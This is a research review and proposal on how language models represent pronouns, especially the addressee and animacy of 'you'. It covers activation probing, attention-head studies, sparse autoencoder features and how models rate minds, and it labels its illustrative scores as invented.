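More recently, *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) looked directly at activations in models that process text and also generate images. The researchers wrote 20 pairs of texts in which only the verb determines what "it" refers to. In one pair, a candle and a sandwich are on a table, and "it" refers to the sandwich in "He ate it" and to the candle in "He lit it". The researchers took the activation at "it", inserted that activation into a request for a photo and had the model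 generate the image.

Both texts in a pair mention the same two objects in the same order, so an activation that merely reflected the last noun would produce the same picture for both. A pair counted as a success only if both pictures were correct. Show-o2 succeeded on 16 of the 20 pairs, SenseNova-U1 on 4, and BAGEL and HunyuanImage-3.0 on none. But the three weaker models often answered questions about the referent correctly in words, and Braun and colleagues stress that a failed picture does not prove the activation lacks the information.

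This is close to the experiment needed for "you", but it tests which object "it" refers to, not how animate that object is. The verbs also give direct clues, since "ate" suggests food whatever the pronoun. No published study appears to have kept "you" fixed while varying the addressee, so the rest of this section describes a proposed experiment with invented scores.

### An experiment for "you"

Each prompt below ends with the same unfinished sentence, *"You are very*, and only the earlier context changes:

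| Addressee | Context before "You are very" |
|---|---|
| Person | Anna and Tom came across a nurse. The nurse was familiar to them from last year. Anna turned to the nurse beside Tom and said, |
| Dog | Anna and Tom came across a dog. The dog was familiar to them from last year. Anna turned to the dog beside Tom and said, |
| Stone | Anna and Tom came across a stone. The stone was familiar to them from last year. Anna turned to the stone beside Tom and said, |
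| AI system | Anna and Tom came across a chatbot. The chatbot was familiar to them from last year. Anna turned to the chatbot beside Tom and said, |
| Talking stone | Anna and Tom came across a stone. The stone was telling jokes and asking for tea. Anna turned to the stone beside Tom and said, |
| Talking chatbot | Anna and Tom came across a chatbot. The chatbot was telling jokes and asking for tea. Anna turned to the chatbot beside Tom and said, |
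| Statue of a person | Anna and Tom came across a nurse. The nurse was carved from marble and never moved. Anna turned to the nurse beside Tom and said, |
| Statue of a dog | Anna and Tom came across a dog. The dog was carved from marble and never moved. Anna turned to the dog beside Tom and said, |

The contexts all have the same number of words, so "You" is always in the same position unless the tokenizer splits one of the nouns into several tokens. A full experiment would also include a talking nurse, a talking dog and a marble stone, with dozens of nouns of each kind and several wordings of the story. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) similarly compares activations for the same message presented in the role of assistant, user or system.

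The talking stone and the statue of the nurse are useful together because three explanations predict different results for them:

| What the score follows | Talking stone, compared with plain stone | Statue of a nurse, compared with plain nurse |
|---|---|---|
| The usual animacy of the noun | No change | No change |
| Animacy in this story | Higher | Lower |
| How unusual the text is | Changes in one direction | Changes in the same direction |

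The last row matters because activations also contain information about how predictable a text is. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple linear method could recover a moderately large share of this information from activations. If a researcher tested only the talking stone, a higher score could reflect the strangeness of the story rather than the pronoun's referent.

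#### Which activation to read

The main measurement is the activation at "You". A second measurement at "very", where the model predicts the next word, shows what information is available for that prediction.

Before interpreting either, the researcher should check that the model can identify the addressee by asking "Who is Anna talking to?" after a separate copy of each prompt. *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025) reports that GPT-4o struggled to identify who was being addressed in three-person conversations, although some cases depended on where the speaker was looking. The texts about Anna are much simpler, but if the model fails the check on a prompt, the results from that prompt provide little evidence about animacy.

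The researcher should record every layer, because relevant information may be present in only some of them. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), a study of how models retrieve facts from a text, the activation first encoded the person, then the fact's location, and then the fact itself. The location signal could be transferred between texts in a range of late-middle layers. Braun and colleagues asked Show-o2 questions that depended on an unnamed object, such as the elephant in a question about the largest land animal. Just before the answer, their method recovered the object in 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and in none at layer 27.

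Late-middle layers are therefore a reasonable first guess for "you", though neither study tested that pronoun. The researcher can choose a layer using practice prompts and then score the test prompts, because choosing the layer with the largest difference in the test prompts would exaggerate the result.

The animacy axis needs its own check. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end. An axis built from ordinary sentences might similarly fail inside a story about a talking stone. Adding ordinary nouns such as "horse" and "cup" to some stories would show whether the axis still orders them correctly by animacy.

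### Controls for nouns that are only mentioned

If this experiment fails, the most likely reason is that attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, copies some information from "dog" to "You" no matter who is being addressed.

The control is a version of each text in which Anna addresses Tom:

- Anna turned to **the dog beside Tom** and said, "You are very
- Anna turned to **Tom beside the dog** and said, "You are very

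The two versions contain the same words, so a classifier that sees only the words and not their order cannot distinguish them. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a study of how models represent a speaker's intentions, used a similar word-list control and also tested its probe on phrasings left out of the training. Testing on new phrasings is needed here too, because a probe could learn to look for whatever follows "turned to". The probe should also work on "Anna asked the dog".

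"Dog" is closer to "You" in the control than in the original. If closer nouns have a stronger effect, the control will overestimate that effect, which makes a false positive less likely.

#### A difference of differences

Suppose the experiment produced these average animacy scores at "You" (all invented):

| Thing in the story | Anna addresses the thing | Anna addresses Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5.9 | 5.4 |
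| Stone | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Talking stone | 4.6 | 4.9 |

When Anna addresses the dog or the stone, the two scores differ by 5.9 − 3.5 = 2.4. When she addresses Tom and only mentions the dog or the stone, the scores still differ by 5.4 − 4.5 = 0.9. The part of the difference that depends on the dog or stone being the addressee is therefore 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.5, which a study without the Tom control would have reported as 2.4.

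Even the 1.5 may not reflect animacy. A model that correctly works out who is being addressed might then copy the noun "dog" to "You", and the axis would measure how animate dogs usually are. The talking stone tests this, because the noun is "stone" in both stories. The scores for the talking stone and the plain stone differ by 4.6 − 3.5 = 1.1 when Anna addresses the stone and by 4.9 − 4.5 = 0.4 when she addresses Tom. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves 0.7.

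The noun cannot explain that 0.7, and neither can the mere presence of words such as "jokes" and "tea", since those words also appear when Anna addresses Tom. The peanut stories lacked this control. The model may still attach the idea of joke-telling to the stone without representing the stone as alive. If the effect also appears when the stone is described as asleep, frightened or hungry, animacy becomes a better explanation than any one of these traits.

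The subtraction assumes that a nearby noun adds the same amount to the score whoever or whatever the speaker addresses. That may be wrong if, for example, "You" already scores so high when said to Tom that a nearby "dog" can hardly raise it further. Repeating the control with a lamp in Tom's place would test this.

### Activations compared with continuations

Researchers can also compare next-word probabilities without using the activations. After "You are very", they might add up the probabilities of words suited to living things, such as "hungry", "clever" and "kind", and separately those of words suited to objects, such as "smooth", "shiny" and "solid". The continuation score is the base-2 logarithm of the first total divided by the second. In another invented example, the totals for the plain stone are 0.02 for living things and 0.08 for objects, so the score is log₂(0.02 / 0.08) = −2.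 The totals for the talking stone are 0.06 and 0.03, so its score is 1.

This method needs no animacy axis, and it measures the model's behavior, but choosing the words is difficult. Hanna and colleagues first tried to sort all possible next words into animate and inanimate groups, but the results were too noisy, so they compared whole probability distributions instead. The same solution would work here, with the plain nurse and the plain stone as the two reference points.

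Word probabilities also depend on much besides animacy. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) lists word frequency, common word combinations and plausibility as influences. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models' predictions do not reliably separate sentences describing unlikely events from those that are impossible because an object does something only a living thing can do. Comparing the same words after every prompt cancels differences in their overall frequency, but not the association between "stone" and "smooth". Tests of continuations therefore need the versions addressed to Tom as much as tests of activations do.

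The two methods can give different results. Activations at "You" might distinguish the talking stone from the plain one while the continuations hardly change, because a model may not use all the information it has. The continuations might also differ when the activations at "You" do not, because attention at "very" can draw on "stone" and "jokes" directly. A continuation score can therefore show that a model's output depends on who is being addressed, but not that the activation at "You" contains that information.

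## Tracing how a pronoun is linked to its referent

Suppose a model is given the unfinished text *Anna turned to the dog beside Tom and said, "You are very*. The dog's animacy can affect the activation at "You" only if the model distinguishes the dog from Tom, identifies the dog as the addressee, and transfers information about the dog's properties to "You", not just to "very", where it predicts the next word.

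### Keeping the candidates apart

Researchers call the link between a thing and its properties binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied it with texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A model could find "Ann" by position (the second clause), through the word "pie", or through a direct pointer to "Ann". They swapped activations between pairs of texts in which each route led to a different answer. Position worked well at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of a list of 20, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of a small Gemma model's behaviour, and the other two routes mattered more.

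The texts about Anna contain so few candidate referents that a model may be able to identify the right one from position alone. In both versions of the Tom control, the addressee comes before the bystander, so some test texts should put the bystander first, as in "With Tom beside her, Anna turned to the dog".

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that one token can hold information about two characters at once. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes to read each character's personality from the model's activations at full stops. When Alice was described just before Bob, the probes could read both characters' traits at a full stop in Bob's description. The model represented the two traits along largely unrelated directions, which the researchers call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

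The model used the second slot only for some purposes. When Bogdan and Lindsey changed the information about Alice on Bob's tokens, the change affected answers to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect on whether the model reported that someone in the list was tall. Changing Alice's own tokens did affect that answer.

An animacy axis built from nouns probably reflects whether the thing named by the current token is animate. At the token "you", the model might encode the addressee's animacy along a different direction, which the axis would miss. A researcher who finds no effect should therefore train a second probe on pronouns with known referents before concluding that the model doesn't represent the addressee's animacy.

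### Choosing a referent and carrying its properties

Each layer has several attention heads, which draw information from different earlier tokens. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) looked for the heads involved in choosing a pronoun in Qwen3-1.7B. They compared unfinished sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" with versions that have "bike" in place of "sister".

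The model favours "them" after the sentence containing "Mary and her sister" and "her" after the one containing "Mary and her bike". Dang and colleagues replaced the output of individual attention heads on the first sentence with their output on the second, and measured how far the probability of "them" fell. A head in layer 13 links pronouns already in the text to their antecedents, attending from "he" to "John", for example. A head in layer 17 attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister" but only to part of "Mary and her bike". Two heads in layer 23 then attend to both people in the first sentence and mainly to Mary in the second.

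This is some of the closest evidence that animacy affects how a model chooses a referent. But the researchers deliberately used verbs that don't suit objects, such as "waved at" and "laughed at", so the heads may respond to how well "bike" fits the verb rather than to animacy.

A model that links a pronoun to its referent may not copy the referent's properties to the pronoun. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) examined whether the words around a name store information about the person or thing named. The researchers blocked attention from the final position to the name itself, so that the model could recover the name only if the surrounding words had stored it. These words generally had not, except for descriptions closely associated with the name, but they did help the model find the name when it could still attend to it. The experiment did not test pronouns, but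 "you" could work in the same way, helping later tokens find "dog" while storing little information about dogs itself.

### Pronoun fidelity

The most detailed study of how these processes compete is by Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. Pronoun fidelity means continuing to use the pronoun that a text has already given someone, as in this example modelled on theirs:

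> The technician mentioned that they were running late. The customer was cheerful, because she had just come back from holiday. The technician promised that ___ would finish the job by noon.

The correct answer is "they", and the models chose from forms of "he", "she" and "they". People make almost no errors on this task, but models are much less accurate when the sentence about the customer is included. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 83 to 51 per cent with such a sentence, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 93 to 82 per cent.

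Trinley and colleagues tested three mechanisms. Under group binding, the model retrieves the technician together with the pronoun the text used for the technician, which gives "they". Under recency, it repeats the last pronoun, "she". Under stereotype, it uses the pronoun it associates with the occupation, which is "he" for most of the models.

#### Boundless Distributed Alignment Search

Distributed Alignment Search looks for the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information, by transplanting that part from one text to another:

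1. Run the model on a base text and a source text, and record the activation at the same layer and position in each.
2. Rotate both activations, which means describing them with a new set of perpendicular directions.
3. Replace some of the base activation's coordinates with those from the source.
4. Rotate the result back and let the model finish processing the base text.
5. Compare the output with the pronoun the proposed mechanism predicts, and adjust the rotation to improve the match over many pairs of texts.

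The invented animacy axis from earlier, (0.6, 0.8), can illustrate the swap. Suppose the base activation is (−1, 7) and the source activation is (6, 8). The base scores 5 along the axis and 5 along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), while the source scores 10 and 0. The swap replaces the base's animacy score with the source's and keeps the base's perpendicular score, which gives 10 and 5. In the original coordinates, the new activation is (2, 11).

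The real method learns the rotation from whether the swap changes the output, whereas Li's axis came from averaging nouns. The "boundless" version also learns how many coordinates to swap, starting with a gradual boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates and sharpening it during training.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model's output after the swap matches the output predicted from the mechanism. A high value can mislead because such a flexible search can sometimes find directions that produce even arbitrary changes in output.

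#### Where the three mechanisms lie

Trinley and colleagues ran the search on six models from four families, all trained to follow instructions. They intervened at the last token of the prompt, just before the model's answer. These are the highest accuracies from their search across layers, with the layer in brackets:

| Model | Group binding | Stereotype | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 (8) | 0.74 (8) | 0.78 (8) |
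| OLMo-2-1B | 0.78 (12) | 0.60 (2) | 0.78 (6) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.94 (14) | 0.67 (14) | 0.64 (16) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.62 (10) | 0.76 (10) | 0.72 (5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 (10) | 0.90 (15) | 1.00 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 (14) | 0.84 (7) | 0.76 (14) |

The layers are less certain than they appear in the table. For OLMo-2-7B, another table in the paper gives layers 8, 6 and 0 for the same three mechanisms, and the text swaps the last two. The accuracies also come from a mixed set of texts, in which two mechanisms sometimes predict the same pronoun.

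To separate the mechanisms, the researchers built three sets of 14,400 text pairs. In each set, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source text and the third can predict a different one. They tested each learned rotation on all three sets. Recency was clearly distinct in Gemma-2-9B, where its rotation scored 0.99 on the set designed to isolate it and 0.12 and 0.00 on the other two. The rotations for group binding and stereotype tended to score high or low together, so they seem to use overlapping parts of the activation.

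#### How the mechanisms combine

Trinley and colleagues fitted a formula for all ten models in the study, including four with 27 to 72 billion parameters. In the formula, each mechanism adds weight to the pronoun it predicts. In an invented example, group binding adds 0.69 to "they", recency adds 1.61 to "she" and stereotype adds 1.10 to "he". Raising *e* to each of these powers gives about 2, 5 and 3, so the predicted probabilities are 20, 50 and 30 per cent.

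The paper reports that the combination accounts for 91 to 99.5 per cent of model behaviour. These figures are Jensen-Shannon similarities, which measure how alike two sets of probabilities are, not how often the formula picks the right pronoun. Suppose a model gives "he", "she" and "they" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the formula gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The formula's top pronoun differs from the model's, but the similarity is still about 0.93.

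Removing recency and stereotype from the formula usually reduced the similarity most, for example from 0.915 to 0.700 in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing group binding often made little difference, and in OLMo-2-13B it raised the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. Trinley and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on recency and stereotype. However, the comparison favours those two because the formula gives each of them a separate weight for every pronoun, but group binding only one weight. The extra weights could account for a general preference for "he", for example. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) independently supports the role of recency. When the context contained an earlier pronoun, that pronoun predicted the model's choice better than stereotypes or grammar did.

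Trinley and colleagues also disabled attention heads. In OLMo-2-1B, disabling the 11 heads that contributed most to retrieving the technician's pronoun reduced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while disabling 11 random heads reduced it by only 0.07. There were generally more heads that repeat the last pronoun, and each had a smaller effect. But in Qwen2.5-7B, disabling one of them raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. This suggests that the model had the right pronoun available but the most recent one was overriding it, although each of these tests used only 50 examples.

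#### The same competition for "you"

Similar mechanisms could affect "you", with the usual addressee taking the place of the occupational stereotype. In "Anna turned to the dog beside Tom", binding points to the dog, but recency points to Tom, and so does a general expectation that speakers address people. A human-like score could therefore have either cause. If a lamp replaces Tom, the three explanations separate:

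| Explanation | Referent of "You" in "Anna turned to the dog beside the lamp" |
|---|---|
| Binding | The dog |
| Recency | The lamp |
| Usual addressee | A person |

Since a dog and a person can have equal animacy scores, this test also needs a probe that distinguishes people from animals.

### When one word changes the referent

Recency and grammar cannot explain every choice of referent. Most readers of "Mary asked her daughter Sally if she understood the assignment" take "she" to be Sally. If "daughter" is changed to "tutor", most take "she" to be Mary, because a tutor would know whether Mary had understood.

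Simovic and Chambers (2026), in *Perspective Reasoning as a Determinant of Entities’ Prominence in Discourse*, tested how 60 people interpret an ambiguous pronoun. Readers took "he" to mean Max 12.5 per cent of the time in "Max asked his son Gerald if he understood the assignment correctly", but 85.8 per cent of the time when "his son" was changed to "his tutor".

Leon Villagra, Simovic and Chambers (2025), in *The emergence of flexible perspective reasoning in large language models*, tested language models on the same kind of sentence. They identified layers whose activations affect the inference, then perturbed those activations to check that they caused the model's choice. They also followed models through training to see when a preference for grammatical subjects appears and when the more flexible inference emerges. The abstract doesn't include figures or the names of the models and layers,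 so readers can learn the method from it but not yet which layer to choose.

These sentences suit research on "you" because they are reported questions. In direct speech, Mary would ask her daughter "Do *you* understand the assignment?" and her tutor "Do *I* understand the assignment?" The indirect version replaces both pronouns with "she". A researcher could compare the activation at "she" in the two sentences, where one earlier word determines whether it refers to the speaker or the addressee. Both referents are people, so animacy would not explain any difference.

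### Which layer to read

Schulz, in *(Where) do LLMs learn cross-linguistic pronoun biases?*, offers a profile across every layer of BERT and its French counterpart, CamemBERT. In "The pilot saw the engineer before he went home", English speakers tend to take "he" as the pilot, while French speakers tend to choose the engineer in the French version. Schulz used 16 such sentences in each language. At each layer, she measured whether the pronoun's activation was more similar to that of the pilot or the engineer, and correlated the difference with people's choices:

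| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.41 | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.43 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | −0.05 |

Agreement with human preferences peaks at layers 9 to 11 and disappears at layer 12, where both models favour the grammatical object, "the engineer". Examining only the last layer would have shown no relationship.

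The peak may look stronger than it is. The correlation combines two languages, each with its own model. If French readers and CamemBERT both lean towards the object, the overall correlation can be high even if neither model predicts which sentences within a language people find most ambiguous. The analysis also uses cosine similarity, which Timkey and van Schijndel found to depend heavily on a single dimension at layer 11 of BERT. Schulz mentions no correction for this in the abstract. Repeating the analysis within each language, with standardised activations, would address both problems.

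The other studies also point to different layers, partly because they examined different tokens:

| Source and model | What the layers are linked to | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Schulz, BERT and CamemBERT | Human-like similarity between a pronoun and its candidates | 9–11 of 12 |
| Dang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Connecting an existing pronoun to its antecedent | 13 of 28 |
| Dang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Choosing the next pronoun | 23 of 28 |
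| Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | Retrieving a bound word at the last token | 16–18 of 26 |
| Trinley and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Choosing a pronoun at the last token | 8 of 32 |

The layer-13 head is the most relevant result from a chatbot-style model for the activation at "You", because it operates at a pronoun already in the text. If "you" works similarly, its activation may not contain information about the referent until about halfway through the network, and a probe in an early layer would miss it. Later layers are a better starting point for the next-word prediction at "very", though the Llama result is an exception.

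Researchers should not assume that these numbers carry over directly from one type of model to another. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) found that when several earlier words hint at the right pronoun, models that read in both directions, such as BERT, tend to rely on the earlier hints, while models that read only from left to right rely on the later ones. Even within one model, information about which candidate a pronoun refers to may not peak in the same place as information about how animate the candidate is, so researchers should plot the two separately.

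### First and second person

All the experiments above used third-person pronouns or names, and there is much less evidence about "I" and "you". *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans and Even More So for Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports the behavioural result given in its title. Its tasks included choosing between words such as "mine" and "yours" while playing a character in a picture, which requires knowing who is speaking and who owns what.

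Quoted speech adds a second viewpoint, because the characters may not know everything the reader knows. In *Referential choice in direct speech*, Jasinskaja tested whether this affects the choice between a name and a pronoun. In one story, Bill says that Amy wants to sell the boat. The narrator either says several sentences about the boat or only thinks them, and then says aloud, "[She/Amy] is asking a fair price." The reader sees the sentences about the boat in both versions, but Bill hears them only in the first.

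Among 80 people, this difference had a small effect on the choice, with a regression coefficient of 0.35. Mentioning Amy again just before the final line had a larger effect (1.36). For Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of the recent mention was much larger (3.34), and what Bill had heard had no reliable effect (0.19). When Jasinskaja asked the model to explain each choice, both effects were statistically reliable and close to the human pattern, at 1.04 for the recent mention and 0.24 for what Bill had heard. The model's choices can therefore depend on what a character has heard, but whether they do depends on the prompt. The study tested "she" rather than "you" and did not examine activations.

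Sahana Kowshik's project *Grammatical Person Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to this report's subject. It tests whether models represent the distinction between "I" and "you" along a single direction, and whether shifting activations along that direction changes the output. The published description is a short summary and gives no results.

Such a direction would be easy to confuse with animacy. In an assistant's replies, "I" refers to an AI system and "you" usually refers to a person, so a direction learned only from replies would mix grammatical person with the difference between people and machines. Adding the user's messages separates them:

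| Pronoun | Referent in the user's message | Referent in the assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | The user | The assistant |
| "you" | The assistant | The user |

Comparing the rows measures the effect of grammatical person, since each referent appears once in each row. Comparing the two cells for the user with the two for the assistant measures the effect of the referent, since each pronoun appears once in each pair. If the first comparison shows a large difference and the second shows none, the model distinguishes "I" from "you" in these texts, but there is no evidence that it distinguishes the user from the assistant at those words.

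### Features with two descriptions

Researchers can also use a sparse autoencoder to look for the parts of an activation that respond to "you" without choosing a direction in advance. This small network rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. Another language model usually labels each feature after reading examples of text that activate it.

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues such features, gives one feature in Google's Gemma several labels. According to one label, the feature responds to the pronoun "you". According to another, it responds to signs that the assistant is speaking or that someone is addressing it, including speaker labels and markers between turns. Many chat messages fit both labels. For example, "Can you shorten this?" contains the pronoun and addresses the assistant. The feature's page has no example texts that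 could show which label is more accurate.

A feature in Llama 3.1 8B has a similar problem. One label on its Neuronpedia page is "I or you", and another describes it as responding to "you" when the assistant addresses the user. The first label is too broad. The feature is active on 0.016 per cent of tokens, and "you" alone is far more common than that in ordinary English, so the feature cannot respond to every "I" and "you".

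A label can also describe a grammatical idea when the feature tracks an ordinary word. Neuronpedia describes another feature as referring to grammatical persons, but the output words this feature most promotes are "person", "Person" and "PERSON". It may respond to phrases such as "third person" in discussions of grammar, in which case it would not help find the difference between "I" and "you".

A few short texts would separate the readings of the "you" features:

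| Text | The word "you" | Assistant speaking or addressed | Assistant addressing the user as "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user writes, "Can you shorten this?" | Active | Active | Inactive |
| A user writes, "Shorten this, please." | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| The assistant writes, "You asked for a shorter version." | Active | Active | Active |
| A character in a novel tells his car, "You look tired." | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
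| A user pastes in an email that says, "You still owe me a reply." | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

The second text contains no "you", so the researcher has to check the feature's activation at every token. In the other texts, the prediction is for the activation at "you". A feature that responds to the email but not to the novel would fit none of the columns. This pattern would suggest that the feature detects the pronoun only within a chat.

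A feature that appears to distinguish a chatbot from a stone might be responding to the chat format, so the researcher should run the chat examples with and without the markers that normally surround each turn. *As a Language Model* (2026) compared models before and after training as assistants, and found that adding the markers changed how the trained models wrote about themselves. On questions about themselves, the trained models' activations without the markers lay on average only 38 per cent of the way from the activations before this training to those of the trained models with markers. Neuronpedia has a feature labelled as the pronoun "you" in Pythia-70M, a small model with no assistant training, so a feature that appears to represent the word itself can develop without such training.

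## Adding AI systems and the model itself to the comparison

Li's axis runs from scenery to animals and has no good place for a chatbot, which holds conversations and refuses requests as people do but isn't alive. If "You" scored halfway along the axis when said to a chatbot, that could mean the model represents chatbots either as partly alive or as lifeless things that talk.

A good score for "chatbot" would show how a model represents AI systems as a category, but not how it represents its own role in a conversation or what it actually is. For example, a model could represent chatbots as lifeless while playing a cheerful consultant in its own replies. Activations, ratings and self-descriptions provide evidence about how a model represents AI systems and its own role, but none of them establishes that it has experiences.

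### Four axes instead of one

Psychologists had already found that a single scale is too few for minds. In 2007, Gray, Gray and Wegner asked about 2,400 people to compare 13 characters, two at a time, on 18 mental capacities. The answers followed two dimensions: experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and joy, and agency, the capacity to plan, act and control oneself. Metzgar, in *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, a set of unpublished slides, lists the scores, including these:

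| Character | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| "You" (the person answering) | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Adult woman | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Baby, five months old | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| God | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Robot | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The baby ranks far above God for experience but far below God for agency. "You" ranks first on both, but it refers to a human respondent here, so we can't apply the result to "you" when it is said to a machine.

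AI systems need at least two more axes. One is biological life. The other is humanness, meaning resemblance to people in body, language or conduct. The positions below, from 0 to 10, are invented to show how the rankings can differ. The second column suggests a contrast that could help build each axis:

| Axis | Contrast | Person | Dog | Chatbot | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological life | A living fern and a plastic one | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
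| Humanness | A mannequin and a crate | 10 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Agency | A robot that picks its own route and one that a person steers | 10 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Experience | A patient who feels the needle and one under anaesthetic | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The chatbot ties with the stone for life, beats the dog for humanness and agency, and falls well below the dog for experience.

A single axis from stone to dog would hide all of this. Its direction is (10, 6, 5, 8) and its length is 15. The chatbot's score is (0 × 10 + 9 × 6 + 6 × 5 + 2 × 8) / 15, or about 6.7, and the dog's is 15, which puts the chatbot 44 per cent of the way from stone to dog. A tree with 10 for life and 0 for everything else also scores 6.7, so the axis can't distinguish a living tree from a chatbot that talks but isn't alive.

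This arithmetic treats the four axes as perpendicular. In a real model they would probably overlap, because most things that feel are also alive and able to act. So a researcher should report the angles between the axes and test each axis on cases where the properties don't occur together, such as the plastic fern.

### Human and AI conversation partners

Metzgar's main experiment comes close to changing the referent of "you" from a person to an AI system. Two copies of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a 2023 chat model, held 2,000 five-turn conversations with each other. One copy's prompt described its partner as, for example, "Gregory (a human)" or "ChatGPT (an AI)". In a control version, the prompt gave "a human" or "an AI" as a meaningless code word for the session.

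The partner's label changed 17 of 23 measures of the conversation. The first copy asked more questions and used more fillers and more phrases about mental states when its partner was labelled human, and it was more polite and positive when its partner was labelled AI. The code word changed none of the measures. *Comparing LLM and Human Responses to Human- and AI-labeled Partners*, which appears to be the published behavioural paper behind the slides, applied the same design to GPT-3.5-turbo.

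Metzgar then trained a linear classifier at each of 41 layers to recover the label from the activation just before the first copy replied. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time:

| Prompt | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's name and label | 79.5% | 73.6% |
| Code word | 55.0% | 51.7% |

The classifiers clearly detected something that depended on the partner prompt, but it may not have been whether the partner was human. The partner prompt contained names such as "Gregory" and "ChatGPT", whereas the code-word prompt contained only "a human" or "an AI". A classifier that detected traces of the names would therefore succeed with the partner prompt and fail with the code-word prompt. The partner label also changed the style of the conversation, which a classifier could pick up several turns later. The code-word control can't rule this out, because the code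 word didn't change the style. Labels such as "Gregory (an AI)" would control for the names, and pairing each finished transcript with both labels would control for the style.

To find out what the partner direction represented, Metzgar compared it with directions for particular concepts, each built from 40 prompts about humans and 40 about AI systems. The prompts for emotions, for example, contrast a human taking a deep breath to calm down with an AI running a scheduled cooldown. All ten mental and social concepts matched the partner direction better than a biological control did. The control is useful because it also contrasts humans with AI systems, pairing a human's dividing cells with an AI's replicating subroutines. The result suggests that the partner direction has more to do with minds than with biological life, which is a reason to measure the two separately.

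Metzgar also pushed activations towards the "human partner" end while the model answered 60 questions, and 13 of 21 language measures changed. In the sample answer, about a noisy neighbour, the model added "\*smile\*", "\*giggle\*" and "\*blush\*" to its advice. Those words describe the speaker, so the intervention may have changed the character the model was playing as well as, or instead of, its representation of the partner.

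None of these classifiers was trained on the pronoun itself. A direct extension would be to apply them to "you" in the first copy's replies, where it refers to the partner.

#### What models infer about their users

Most research on how chatbots represent the user assumes that the user is a person. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found directions in several open-weight chatbots that correspond to inferences about the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. Their causal tests suggest that these directions influence the chatbots' replies. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) studied inferences from names, occupations and preferences.

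This "user model" could easily distort a comparison of addressees. Suppose a chatbot's replies address a retired nurse in one set of texts and a second chatbot in the other. A probe that separates "you" in the two sets may rely on age or occupation instead of humanness. The human addressees should vary in all four of Chen and colleagues' attributes, so that no attribute distinguishes people from machines.

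A forum experiment, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, suggests that such inferences can also be slow to update when the user changes. The model's representation of the user's age changed at once when the text announced a new user, but usually took about one turn to change without an announcement. This is a single informal study of age, but it is a good reason to state any change of addressee explicitly.

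### How models rate minds

Asking a model to rate minds is simpler than reading its activations, but it produces only text answers. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B questions such as "To what extent does a cheetah experience emotions?" The models answered each question 100 times on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2023, 500 people in the United States had rated animals, chatbots, other technology and natural things such as the ocean on the same scale.

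According to the paper's results section, the models' average ratings were lower than people's for all four groups. According to its discussion section, however, the models attributed more mind to technology than people did. The finding that the models gave animals lower ratings than people did is more reliable because it appears in both sections.

The averages can't give these things separate scores for agency and experience. The questions about animals, technology and natural things covered intentions, emotions, consciousness, free will and having a mind of one's own, but each question was about a different thing or group. For example, the models rated a cheetah's emotions and a fish's free will, but not a cheetah's free will or a fish's emotions. The chatbot questions left out consciousness and free will. Asking every question about every item would allow separate scores.

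The models also rated themselves on consciousness, sentience, agency, personhood and having a soul. Their answers about their own consciousness resembled their answers about chatbots in general. The word "you" in the question may have led the models to apply what they had learned about chatbots as a group. Kim and colleagues found that safety training lowers models' ratings of non-human minds, including their own, so a low self-rating may reflect what the model learned to say.

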